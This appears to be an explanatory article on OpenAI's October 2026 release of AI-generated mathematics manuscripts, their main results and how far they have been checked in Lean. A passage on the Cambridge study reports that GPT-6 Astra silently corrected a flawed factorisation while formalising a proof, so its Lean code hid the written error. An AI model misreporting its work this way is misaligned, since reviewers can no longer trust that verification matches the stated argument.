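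The number 7/8 comes from the method of proof and has no special meaning. In Liu (2026), *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis*, the first stage of the proof gives a boundary of 11/12. The second stage brings in extra prime factors, whose total size depends on a parameter ℓ, and moves the boundary to 11/12 − ℓ/4. One of the error terms vanishes as long as ℓ is at most 1/6, and taking ℓ = 1/6 gives 7/8.

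In a paper dated 10 October, four days after the release, Liu let ℓ grow slightly, reached 0.874957, and proved that no other choice of parameters can do better with the same estimates. *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) added a further estimate and lowered the figure to 0.8748867. That is about 0.0001 below 7/8, while the Riemann hypothesis requires a reduction of 0.375, to 1/2, which tuning this argument could not achieve.

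Other mathematicians have extended the theorem or tried to simplify its proof. *Averages of Artin characters and their relation to the Davenport–Heilbronn theorem* (2026) credits Cureton and Thorner with a version for every Dedekind zeta function, the counterpart of ζ for a larger number system. Their boundary is 31/32, and they used an AI system, AxiomProver, to generate and verify the proof. The paper then uses a result of this kind to sharpen its own error terms, which is the sort of application Radziwiłł had in mind. Ji (2026), in *Proof of Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q(i)*, gives a shorter argument based on the Gaussian integers. Its boundary is only 599/600, which at x = 10^80 would give an error larger than the number of primes up to x, so the argument's value is that it is much easier to follow.

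According to Liu, the Lean formalisation covers the 7/8 statement for ζ, Dirichlet L-functions and a related family, but not the applications later in the manuscript. OpenAI also published a companion manuscript that reaches only 11/12, and Xie says this is the one that people edited. Georgia Tech's *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Dunn believes the companion manuscript is correct and is reviewing it with other mathematicians.

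In October, Dunn thought it was too early to tell whether the method would help with the full hypothesis. In November, Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, proved the full hypothesis, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. The proof superseded some applications of the October theorem. For example, *A conditional bound Λ≤0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) had used the 7/8 boundary to reduce the upper bound on a constant Λ from 0.2 to 0.13963, but the Riemann hypothesis implies that Λ is exactly 0. The October results on Dirichlet L-functions do not follow from the hypothesis, which concerns only ζ.

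### Colouring the plane

The Hadwiger–Nelson problem, like Erdős's unit distance problem, concerns points exactly one unit apart. The goal is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of an infinite flat sheet so that no two points that distance apart share a colour. This number is called the chromatic number of the plane.

Two colours are too few, because the corners of a triangle with sides of length 1 all need different ones. A figure of seven points called the Moser spindle shows that three are also too few. Two such triangles joined along a side form a diamond. With only three colours, the diamond's two far tips must match, because each has to differ from both middle points, which have different colours. The spindle is two of these diamonds sharing one tip, angled so that their other tips are one unit apart. Both of those tips must have the colour of the shared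 tip, so they match each other, which the rule forbids.

Seven colours are enough. The sheet can be tiled with regular hexagons slightly less than one unit across at their widest, in a repeating pattern of seven colours that keeps hexagons of the same colour more than one unit apart. No two points of the same colour are then exactly one unit apart, because points in the same hexagon are closer than that and points in different hexagons are farther apart.

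For decades, the chromatic number of the plane was known only to be between 4 and 7. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower bound to 5 with a network of points that needs five colours, as *Coloring Monomial Cayley Graphs* (2026) recounts. OpenAI's manuscript raises it to 6, so the number is now either 6 or 7.

De Grey had built a finite set of points, which a computer can check by trying to colour it. The October proof uses a different method. It is hard to prove anything about all colourings because red and blue points may be mixed so finely that the red part has no meaningful area. Mathematicians call a colouring measurable if each colour does have a meaningful area. Kenneth Falconer had proved in 1981 that a measurable colouring needs at least five colours, but specialists thought non-measurable colourings might need fewer.

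The new proof rules out that possibility. The model averages a colouring over many shifted and rotated copies of itself to separate out the colouring's wild part, then shows that this part can be discarded. This leaves a measurable colouring that breaks the rule almost nowhere. So for any k, if a colouring with k colours exists, one that is tame in this sense also exists. The second half of the proof rules out tame colourings with five colours by studying which colours can appear in each direction around a point. The only finite figure in the argument is a Moser spindle, near the end. Xie found no earlier theorem that transfers colourings in this way and classed the idea as new.

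The proof therefore doesn't contain a finite set of points that needs six colours. By an older theorem of Nicolaas de Bruijn and Erdős, such a set must exist, but nobody has found one. *From two heptagrams to a 449-vertex 5-chromatic unit-distance graph* (2026) makes this point and also gives a set of 449 points that needs five colours, where the smallest known before had 509. People who search for such sets now know that a six-colour example exists, although it may be enormous.

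OpenAI's Lean formalisation is about 24,500 lines long and covers the full statement, with no restriction on how the colours are arranged. The statement is short (no function from the plane to a set of five colours obeys the rule), so a person can easily check that Lean has verified the intended theorem.

### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices gives a third of the same size. Each of its n² entries combines a row of the first matrix with a column of the second, which takes n multiplications, so the schoolbook method takes n³ multiplications in total, or eight for two-by-two matrices. According to Quanta Magazine (2021), in 1969 Volker Strassen set out to prove that eight was the minimum and found a way to do it with seven.

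Saving one multiplication in eight compounds because the method can be repeated on smaller blocks. A large matrix can be cut into four blocks, which behave like the entries of a two-by-two matrix, and each block can be cut into four again. Every time the matrix's width, n, doubles, the work grows by a factor of 7 instead of 8. The total therefore grows like n^2.807, since 2^2.807 is about 7. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest exponent that such methods can approach. It can't be less than 2, since just writing down the answer takes n² steps.

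Strassen's later "laser method" lowered the exponent further, and in 1987 Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd used it to reach 2.3755. Progress then almost stopped, and the best published bound before October was 2.371177, an improvement only in the third decimal place, as *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* (2026) points out. OpenAI's manuscript proves that ω is at most 9/4, or 2.25. The table gives n raised to each exponent for a matrix with a million rows, ignoring constant factors.

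| Bound | Exponent | Operations at n = 10^6 |
|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook method | 3 | 10^18 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 7.0 × 10^16 |
| Coppersmith and Winograd, 1987 | 2.3755 | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| Previous record, 2026 | 2.371177 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| October release | 2.25 | 3.2 × 10^13 |
| Lowest conceivable | 2 | 10^12 |

The new bound reduces the count by a factor of about 5.3 from the previous record. The four decades of work from Coppersmith and Winograd's bound to that record had reduced it by about 6%.

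None of this will necessarily make real software faster, because the constant factors left out of the table may be huge. Suppose a method with exponent 2.25 had a constant a million times that of the schoolbook method. It would be faster only when n^0.75 exceeded a million, which means n above 10^8, and a matrix of that size has 10^16 entries. If its constant were just a thousand times that of a method with the previous record exponent, it would overtake that method only at some n beyond 10^24. Programmers mostly use tuned versions of the schoolbook method, and occasionally Strassen's, because on real machines the time spent moving numbers in and out of memory matters as much as the time spent multiplying them.

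OpenAI's proof was even further from practice than that, because it contained no algorithm. It started with polynomial multiplication. Multiplying two polynomials that each have *a* coefficients takes *a*² multiplications by the schoolbook method. But the product has only 2*a* − 1 coefficients, so you can evaluate both polynomials at 2*a* − 1 points, multiply the values in pairs and reconstruct the product from the results. For two quadratics, this takes five multiplications instead of nine.

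The model linked this saving to matrices through Strassen's theory of the asymptotic spectrum, a set of numerical measures of how complex a calculation is. If one of these measures grows like n^(3t) for n × n matrices, the largest possible value of 3t is ω. Because polynomial multiplication takes few operations, a related quantity for polynomials can grow no faster than a^(1/t). The model proved that this quantity grows at least as fast as a^(4/3). So 1/t is at least 4/3, which means t is at most 3/4 and 3t is at most 9/4.

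The new idea is in the argument for the lower bound of a^(4/3). Calculations of this kind break into pieces that share some of their variables, and the laser method has to discard all but one of the pieces that share a variable. According to Xie, the model found a way to keep them all that takes five times the work, but the extra work becomes negligible at large sizes. Researchers had already proved that broad generalisations of the laser method could not get below about 2.3078, so some departure from it was necessary. The framework is less original than this step, and Xie names a 2026 paper by Alman and Li as a template that the manuscript does not cite.

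Experts have taken up this result quickly, perhaps because the main argument is only 13 pages long. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (2026) calls the improvement significant and the ideas new. It extends the bound from the complex numbers to every field, meaning any number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It also proves that no combination of its ingredients can give a bound below 9/4, so going lower will take another idea. In November, *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) gave another proof for every field, replacing Strassen's measures with a tool that goes back to Coppersmith and Winograd.

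*Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) builds the missing algorithm explicitly, using only whole-number arithmetic, and reaches the same exponent. Someone could now write the program, although the exponent doesn't indicate how large a matrix would have to be for the program to be worth using. OpenAI's Lean formalisation covers the bound for the complex numbers.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

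A unique game is a puzzle in which each constraint links two variables, and once you choose a value for one of them, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint. Take four variables, a, b, c and d, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2, with addition wrapping around so that 2 + 1 = 0. The constraints are c = a + 1, c = b + 2, d = a and d = b + 2. The first two imply that a = b + 1, so the third implies that d = b + 1, which contradicts the fourth. Choosing a = 1, b = 0, c = 2 and d = 1 satisfies the first three, so the value of this game, meaning the largest fraction of constraints that can be satisfied at once, is 3/4.

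It is easy to check whether all the constraints of a unique game can hold at once. You choose a value for one variable, work out what values the others must then take, and try the next value if you reach a contradiction. This method fails when even a few constraints have to be broken, because you don't know in advance which ones. In 2002 Subhash Khot conjectured that for any small tolerance, say 1%, there is a number of possible values per variable for which it is NP-hard to tell games where at least 99% of the constraints can hold at once from games where at most 1% can. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems, including many kinds of scheduling and routing, for which nobody has found one.

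Researchers cared about the conjecture mainly because of its consequences for approximation. In the Max-Cut problem, you divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. Finding the best division is NP-hard, but Michel Goemans and David Williamson devised a fast method in the 1990s that always gets at least 87.8% of the best possible number of links. Their method uses semidefinite programming, a standard technique for turning a yes-or-no problem into a smoother geometric one. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher fixed percentage is NP-hard. Earlier results that didn't assume the conjecture had shown this only for guarantees above 16/17, or about 94%.

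*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies the same kind of limit for a whole range of problems: it is NP-hard to do even slightly better than semidefinite programming. The Max-Cut limit, like the factor of two for vertex cover, also has its own direct proof in a companion manuscript. According to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, the companions also cover two problems for which no constant factor is achievable. In Min-UnCut, the goal is to delete the fewest links from a network so that every remaining link runs between two groups of points. In directed feedback vertex set, the goal is to remove the fewest points from a network of one-way links so that no loops remain. For either problem, it is NP-hard even to guarantee a solution within a thousand times the minimum.

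A proof of the conjecture has to show how to turn any logic puzzle of a certain standard kind into a unique game. It must be possible to satisfy nearly all of the game's constraints if the puzzle has a solution, and hardly any if it doesn't. In 2018 Khot, Dor Minzer and Muli Safra completed a proof of a weaker result, in which about half of the constraints, rather than nearly all, can be satisfied when the puzzle has a solution.

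According to Xie, the model's new technique is to hide each value inside a longer string of bits, from which a decoding rule recovers it. The construction then adds random noise to the strings. The noise seldom changes the decoded value, so a real solution survives nearly intact. But it disrupts most strategies that try to satisfy constraints without a real solution, and the remaining strategies are simple enough for the theorem of Khot, Minzer and Safra to handle. In 2018, Boaz Barak, Pravesh Kothari and David Steurer proposed a more complicated test for the same purpose but could not fit it into a complete proof. Xie found no earlier version of the model's technique and classed it as new.

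OpenAI seems not to have asked for this theorem. The reasoning summary shows that the prompt was about the limits of semidefinite programming, and the model arrived at the Unique Games Conjecture as a step towards the answer.

The Lean formalisation runs to 475 files and covers the full statement. It also proves from scratch several major theorems that the argument depends on, including the one by Khot, Minzer and Safra. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, found the written proof hard to follow when she read the manuscript on the night of the release. She told Aaronson, her husband, that it "feels like something written by someone who's on psychedelics", with much that was unclear and a great deal of name-dropping. This was a first impression formed within hours, but she had worked towards the conjecture for much of her career and was one of the people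 best placed to follow the argument.

Rumours of the proof led three computer scientists to rush out their own milestone result before the proof appeared, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026).

Over two decades, researchers had proved many results of the form "if the Unique Games Conjecture is true, then this problem is hard". The theorem's most immediate use is to remove that condition. *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026), from the same month, still lists the statement as a conjecture and uses it to prove a hardness result for networks in which each point has a limited number of links. That result holds unconditionally if OpenAI's proof is correct.

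### Other results, by field

The Hindustan Times noted that the release also includes advances related to three of the five Millennium problems then still open: the Riemann hypothesis, the Hodge conjecture and the Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture. Many of the other results would have been major news if released alone. But in the 38 families, Xie found no new theory on the scale of the great frameworks of modern geometry. The new ideas are mostly devices inside proofs, which often apply an established method in a field where nobody had tried it. The details below come from Xie's survey unless another source is named.

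- Number theory: The Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture concerns elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. It relates a curve's solutions in fractions to the behaviour of an L-function at a single point, and includes an exact formula. The model proved the full formula for curves whose Selmer corank, a measure of how many independent solutions there could be, is 0 or 1. The News International's *AI makes hundreds of math breakthroughs* rightly adds that this is not the complete conjecture. There is no formalisation. Another manuscript, which does have one, shows how badly fractions must approximate π. For any exponent above 2, such as 2.01, a fraction with a large enough denominator q always misses π by at least 1/q^2.01. The best earlier exponent was about 7.103. The fraction 355/113 misses by only about 1/113^3.2, and the theorem means that such lucky approximations eventually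 run out.

- Geometry: The special case of the Hodge conjecture is for abelian varieties with complex multiplication, which are higher-dimensional relatives of the doughnut with unusually many symmetries. With earlier work by James Milne, it also settles the Tate conjecture, a related question, for abelian varieties over finite fields. It has no formalisation. Borsuk's conjecture was that any bounded shape in d dimensions splits into d + 1 pieces of smaller diameter. Mathematicians had known since 1993 that this fails in very high dimensions, and the model found a shape in nine dimensions that needs at least 11 pieces instead of 10. This one does have a formalisation. Two further manuscripts concern Kakeya sets, which contain a line segment of length 1 in every direction. One proves that such a set in four-dimensional space must itself have dimension 4, where the best earlier bound was 3.059.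 Neither has a formalisation, and on 26 October OpenAI announced a result for all dimensions, as reported in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI announces three ‘major’ scientific discoveries in math, computer science and physics*.

- Theoretical computer science: The equation L = BPL is about computers with very little working memory, only in proportion to the logarithm of the input's length. For an input of a million bits, that means some small multiple of 20 bits. The theorem is that letting such a computer toss coins, and make an occasional mistake, never allows it to solve a problem that it could not solve without them. It has a formalisation. The *OpenAI Math Collection* also lists a way to multiply two n-digit numbers in fewer than about n log n steps, a speed that many computer scientists had believed to be the limit.

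- Combinatorics: Hugo Hadwiger conjectured in 1943 that any network needing k colours can be shrunk, by merging linked points and deleting others, to k points that are all linked to one another. The model proved that there are networks of m points that need at least m/2 colours but shrink to fewer than 0.347m such points. The formalisation confirms that these networks exist without producing one. Another manuscript proves Erdős's conjecture that if the reciprocals of a set of whole numbers add up to infinity, the set contains evenly spaced runs of every finite length.

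- Algebra and operator algebras: The free group factor problem had been open since the 1940s, according to the International Business Times. A free group consists of all the strings you can write with a given number of symbols and their inverses, and each such group gives rise to an infinite-dimensional algebra. The question was whether groups with different numbers of symbols, say two and three, give different algebras. The model proved that they all give the same one, and the proof has a formalisation. It also refuted a conjecture of Irving Kaplansky by showing that two non-zero elements of a certain kind of algebra can multiply to give zero. The construction needs 8,258 generators and a random network with at least e^300,000 points, so nobody will ever write it out in full. Lean can still check the reasoning, and OpenAI supplied a formalisation.

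- Logic: If you divide a set into pieces that don't overlap, it seems obvious that there can't be more pieces than elements. For infinite sets this is the Partition Principle, and it follows from the axiom of choice, one of the standard assumptions of mathematics. Logicians had long wanted to know whether the axiom also follows from the principle. According to a manuscript in the *OpenAI Math Collection*, it does not.

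- Mathematical physics: In the 1980s Duncan Haldane predicted that a ring of quantum magnets of a certain type, known as spin-1, has a gap between its lowest energy and the next one up, and that the gap does not close as the ring gets longer. The model's proof of this has no formalisation.

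## How far have the results been checked?

Checking a mathematical result can mean confirming that the proof is valid, confirming that the Lean statement matches the theorem in the paper, or understanding the argument well enough to explain it to someone else. A result can pass one of these checks and fail another. For example, Lean has verified a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but Moshkovitz, an expert on the subject, found the written version hard to follow. A Lean proof establishes a theorem if the formal statement is correct, so doubts about validity mostly concern the manuscripts without Lean proofs.

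### How many results have a Lean proof

Press reports differ on how many of the results came with code that checks them. According to Hindustan Times, only 127 of the solved problems did. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) puts the share at about 42% of the main results, citing the repository. If both figures refer to the 372 result families, 127 is 34% of them, while 42% would be about 156.

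The gap may arise because OpenAI's catalogue of formalisations is incomplete. Xie labelled 19 of the 38 prominent families as having a Lean proof of the main result, but the catalogue left out four of those 19, including the theorems on π and on free group factors. If it left out the same share everywhere, the 127 entries counted there would imply a total of about 161, or 43% of the families, which is close to Infobae's figure. This estimate is uncertain because it relies on only four missing entries and Xie picked famous problems. The 42% could also be a share of the 722 manuscripts, or about 303 of them. On any of these readings, more than half of the results had no Lean proof at release.

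Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that a company representative told Retraction Watch, a website that tracks withdrawn research, that about 50% of the results were published without full verification, a slightly better figure. OpenAI may have been rounding, or counting as verified some results that its staff had checked without Lean.

The 42% is also the latest figure available, since Infobae published it on 29 November. But the rest of that article covers events in October, and OpenAI had promised to keep adding formalisations, so the share may well have been higher by late November.

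Lean coverage varies greatly between fields. In Xie's survey, seven of the nine families in combinatorics and computer science have a Lean proof of the main result, compared with two of the nine in number theory and arithmetic geometry. This is probably because Lean's shared library, Mathlib, covers most undergraduate mathematics but only part of what specialists use. A theorem about finite networks needs few definitions beyond those in the library. For much of modern number theory, somebody would first have to define the objects in Lean and formalize decades of theorems about them.

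Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent Lean expert, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his speciality. Only seven seemed relevant to him, according to an Infobae (2026) report that cites New Scientist. Only one had a Lean proof, which fits the pattern in Xie's survey. The count of seven reflects one specialist's interests and is weak evidence of the quality of the other 23. Buzzard expected mathematicians to take some time to accept the results.

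### The withdrawals of 7 October

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after the release because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error began in a manuscript on Weil classes, which are features of certain very symmetrical shapes. If the Hodge conjecture is true, these features must come from smaller shapes defined by polynomial equations. The manuscript was supposed to prove that they do for one type of eight-dimensional shape.

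Writing a plus instead of a minus can invalidate a proof. Suppose a proof divides by the sum of two terms, each given as 5, so that it divides by 10. If the second term should have been −5, the sum is 0, the division is impossible, and any later step that relies on it is unjustified.

In OpenAI's case the error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had taken from it. The company left notes in the repository explaining the gap. It also revised fourteen other manuscripts. Some of these changes repaired proofs or corrected claims, while others only clarified assumptions or updated a citation.

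Reports differ on who found the problem. According to Fakti, OpenAI says it found the problem in an internal audit. Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits experts but doesn't say whom they worked for. The two accounts could both be true if the experts worked for OpenAI. If the audit did find the error, OpenAI was still auditing the manuscripts when it published them.

The three withdrawn papers belonged to a cluster with no Lean proofs, as thezvi pointed out. The proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, for shapes with complex multiplication, also has no Lean version, but the withdrawals did not affect it because it does not cite those papers. Other results depend on longer chains of papers. The proof about Hilbert's tenth problem uses two other October manuscripts. One of them proves a theorem called modularity at the prime 2, which connects symmetries in number theory with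 functions known as modular forms. That manuscript uses an August 2026 preprint by Thorne, which no journal had refereed when Xie examined it.

If each of these four documents independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The 95% is only an example, and many mistakes can be repaired, but a theorem at the end of a chain is less secure than any single paper in it. A complete Lean proof removes this risk because it has to include a proof of everything it uses. The table, based on Xie's survey, compares some of the best-known results.

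| Result | Lean proof of main result | New work the proof depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | Yes | No other October manuscript |
| Matrix multiplication, exponent 9/4 | Yes | No other October manuscript |
| Hilbert's tenth problem over the rational numbers | No | Two other October manuscripts |
| Birch–Swinnerton-Dyer formula, Selmer corank 0 or 1 | No | Other October manuscripts and a 2025 preprint |
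| Hodge conjecture, complex multiplication | No | No other October manuscript |
| Haldane gap for spin-1 magnets | No, but a Python program checks the calculations | No other October manuscript |

A sign error could do similar damage in topology. One manuscript claims to settle the Kervaire invariant problem at the prime 3, the question of which maps in a certain series between high-dimensional spheres exist. It contains about 1,700 lines of calculations. Several intermediate statements hold only up to an unspecified factor, which could be negative, and they are used in a test where the sign matters. Xie notes that OpenAI supplied no code for repeating the calculations.

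Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch he was not surprised that one error had spread through several manuscripts. According to Infobae, he thought OpenAI should have announced the papers with Lean proofs first, given how sceptical many mathematicians are of AI. That would have prevented these withdrawals and still given mathematicians well over a hundred results, including three of the four most famous computer-science and combinatorics theorems in the release and the theorem on the zeta function. This order would have been better for most readers, but number theorists would have waited longest, and specialists in fields with little Lean coverage could have spent months on questions OpenAI had already answered privately.

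On 26 October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei, makes mathematical sense. It was more cautious with this result, keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists studied it. The committee said it wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) criticised the secrecy because nobody outside could judge the claim in the meantime.

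### Errors and confirmations since then

A few days after the release, thezvi argued that OpenAI's checking must have been good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found more by then if there were many. This argument is somewhat convincing for the famous theorems, which plenty of people opened on the first night, but much less so for a 150-page manuscript in a field with a few dozen specialists. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to be right or fixable but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, he was mainly worried about the manuscripts without Lean proofs.

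The best evidence so far supports Sutherland. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Shurui Liu (2026) reports that an AI tool called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI manuscripts, including those on the four-dimensional Kakeya problem and unit distances in the plane. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions held after revision.

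Liu is one of the tool's developers and has an interest in its success, but the experts' confirmation makes the finding hard to dismiss. Liu doesn't explain how the developers chose the eleven manuscripts. If they chose at random, probably more than three quarters of all the manuscripts contain such a mistake, because at three quarters the chance of finding one in all eleven would be only 0.75¹¹, or about 4%. But the developers may have picked papers that looked doubtful. A paper with a repairable mistake can also still prove its theorem, and human mathematicians publish many such papers.

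OSVerify uses two AI agents: one breaks a proof into parts and proposes possible errors, and the other decides whether each error is real and whether it matters. The developers tested the method on research-level problems with a deliberately weak model, set to wrongly reject at most 5% of valid proofs. It caught 58% of the invalid proofs, compared with about 36% for a vote among sixteen ordinary AI reviews. For the OpenAI manuscripts they used the much stronger GPT-6 Astra, but a report of no errors from such a tool is still weaker evidence than a Lean proof. Liu says OSVerify found an error that affected three places in a draft he had co-written on a number theory problem, after twelve rounds of review by leading AI models had found nothing wrong.

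In November, Liu and Infobae mentioned only the three withdrawals of 7 October. OpenAI has said it will withdraw any manuscript it cannot fix.

Some theorems have gained independent support. Other mathematicians have proved the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication by a different method, and the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis implies the October theorem for the zeta function itself. Three preprints from 2026, by Jin, by Lorist and Schwenninger, and by Luo, prove Crouzeix's conjecture, which limits how large a polynomial of a matrix can be. OpenAI's manuscript proves a stronger version, as Xie explains.

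These three October results already had Lean proofs, so they needed the support least. Among the results without a Lean proof, the Kakeya theorem in four dimensions has a second argument, because OpenAI's announcement of 26 October covers every dimension. But both arguments come from the same company's models, so a mathematician who doubts one will want to read the other just as closely.

### Whether Lean has checked the right statement

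A Lean proof of the wrong statement is of little use, and wrong statements are common. For example, Lean's natural numbers don't include negatives, so subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. The formula (a − b) + b = a looks obviously true, but it is false for these numbers because the left side is 5 when a = 3 and b = 5. Someone writing a theorem in Lean can easily include a false formula like this without noticing.

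*A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) measures how often careful people mistranslate theorem statements into Lean. Its compilers translated the statements of 50 published theorems by hand, reviewed them, and then asked leading AI models to look for mistakes. The models found mistakes in 11 of the translations. In another seven cases, the published theorem was false as printed because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. The compilers fixed the translations before releasing them, and nobody has reported another mistake since. A larger collection, FormalConjectures, held 3,604 statements in October and had already needed 511 corrections of this kind.

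Those 11 mistakes amount to 22%, but that rate does not apply to the October release. It describes translations before the AI audit, and the risk of a mistake also depends on the theorem. Some of OpenAI's theorems, such as the one on colouring the plane, have statements so short that there is little to get wrong. A statement about a physical system or an infinite-dimensional algebra may rest on pages of definitions, and a mistake in any of them changes what Lean has proved.

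Of the 19 prominent families that have a Lean proof of the main result, Xie judged that the Lean statements match the papers in 17. For one of the other two, on the Mahler conjecture about the volumes of convex shapes, the comparison covered only the symmetric case. Xie had not compared the statements for the other, the theorem on the zeta function, but another mathematician has confirmed in a paper what the formalisation covers. The 17 matches are encouraging, but an AI did the reading and Xie did not run the Lean code. OpenAI's catalogue marks the review status of its formalisations as "unchecked".

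The repository makes this kind of comparison easier. OpenAI provides "challenge" files that state a theorem, often with "sorry", a temporary placeholder that Lean accepts, in place of the proof. The proof is stored separately, so a specialist can read the statement without going through hundreds of files of reasoning. But a reader who opens only the challenge file may wrongly conclude that the proof is missing.

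### The Cambridge study of the Navier–Stokes proof

Even when the statement is right, the proof in Lean may differ from the proof in the paper. On the day of the October release, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed this for OpenAI's September proof in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026). They compared two estimates from the 8 September paper with the corresponding passages in the Lean code, working by hand and also asking GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies. Both estimates were different in the Lean code.

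One estimate concerns an equation with a known function F on one side. To control m derivatives of the solution, the paper uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean code uses m + 5. Both proofs split F into waves, one for each point k of a two-dimensional grid, and add up a bound for every wave. Taking m derivatives of the solution multiplies the bound by about |k|^m, and solving the equation multiplies it by another |k|. Each derivative of F divides it by |k|, so m + 4 derivatives leave a bound of about 1/|k|³ for each wave. The number of grid points at distance r grows in proportion to r, so the total behaves like the sum of r × 1/r³, or 1/r², which is finite. The extra derivative in the Lean proof reduces each bound to about 1/|k|⁴, and the sum of these is also finite.

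The difference does not affect the final theorem, because F has derivatives of every order and the rest of the proof passed Lean's check with the weaker estimate. But Lean has not verified the estimate printed in the paper.

The second discrepancy is larger and comes in a step showing that two flows with the same starting conditions must be identical. The paper's estimate limits the effect of pressure using the size of the difference between the flows. The Lean estimate also involves how steeply that difference changes from place to place, and its proof uses a different argument. Neither estimate follows easily from the other.

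Bastounis and colleagues show how such mismatches arise with a much simpler example. They gave GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof relied on the factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, while the original expression gives 1. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without saying so, and produced a valid Lean proof. That proof confirmed the claim but did not reveal the error in the written argument.

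An AI that translates proofs in this way keeps revising its Lean code until Lean accepts it. Lean tests only whether the code proves the theorem, so it also accepts code that repairs the original argument or replaces it with a different one. The study also proves that removing every ambiguity from mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop, which no algorithm can do for all programs. This limits what an automatic translator can guarantee for every possible text, but people can still check a particular paper, as the Cambridge team did.

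The study does not claim that the Navier–Stokes paper contains an error. According to Hindustan Times, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have come up with two distinct proofs, which is consistent with what the study found. OpenAI also describes its code as formalising the paper's "results", which can be done without following the paper's arguments. But many readers will have assumed that the whole paper had been checked in Lean.

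For the October release, this means that a main theorem with a Lean proof stands even if the manuscript contains mistakes. A mathematician who wants to use a lemma from the middle of a manuscript should first find it in the Lean code, because the verified version may be weaker or may not exist. The study examined only two estimates in a single September paper, so it does not establish how many October manuscripts have similar mismatches. It is not evidence that the October theorems are false, and it does not address the results that have no Lean proof.

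### Whether people can follow the arguments

OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished articles, and many readers have had trouble with them. In *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (Information Age, 2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University writes that a senior colleague found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not understand the paper. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

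These complaints are little evidence about validity, because a paper can be unreadable and still be correct. Lee also put one of the high-profile results to GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, and got the response that it was "a serious hallucination". This is weak evidence too, because Lee doesn't identify the result, and rejecting a theorem as too surprising doesn't identify a mistake in its proof.

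Lean code doesn't necessarily help people understand an argument. In the files for L = BPL, the theorem about computers with very little memory, the meaningful names of definitions and lemmas have been replaced with obscure ones. Xie says the statement is still faithful. Lean can check such code without difficulty, but a person trying to learn the method from it has few meaningful names to guide them.

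Reusing an idea from a paper is a better test of understanding than reading the paper to the end. Mathematicians have already reused ideas from the matrix multiplication and zeta function proofs. Xie did the same with a less famous result about how many components a circuit needs to solve a certain problem. OpenAI's manuscript gives a lower limit for circuits three layers deep. Xie combined one of its lemmas with known methods to obtain a lower limit for circuits of any fixed depth of at least three layers.

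## How did mathematicians respond to the way the results were released?

Many mathematicians formed opinions of the October release before anyone had read most of the manuscripts, and those opinions were often more about OpenAI's conduct than its theorems. Mathematicians could judge that conduct against detailed recommendations on how AI companies should release mathematical results, which AGMAI, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, had published a week earlier. OpenAI said it had drawn on these recommendations.

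### How AGMAI was formed

After the Fields medallists' letter of 11 September, OpenAI approached a few mathematicians about creating an external advisory board. According to AGMAI's website, they agreed with the company to set up an independent group instead and invited others to join. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts the group. Its nine members are Gowers, Hairer, François Charles of the École normale supérieure in Paris, Camillo De Lellis and Edward Witten of the Institute, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Ulrike Tillmann of Oxford, Ravi Vakil of Stanford and Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard. Gowers, Hairer and Witten have won the Fields Medal.

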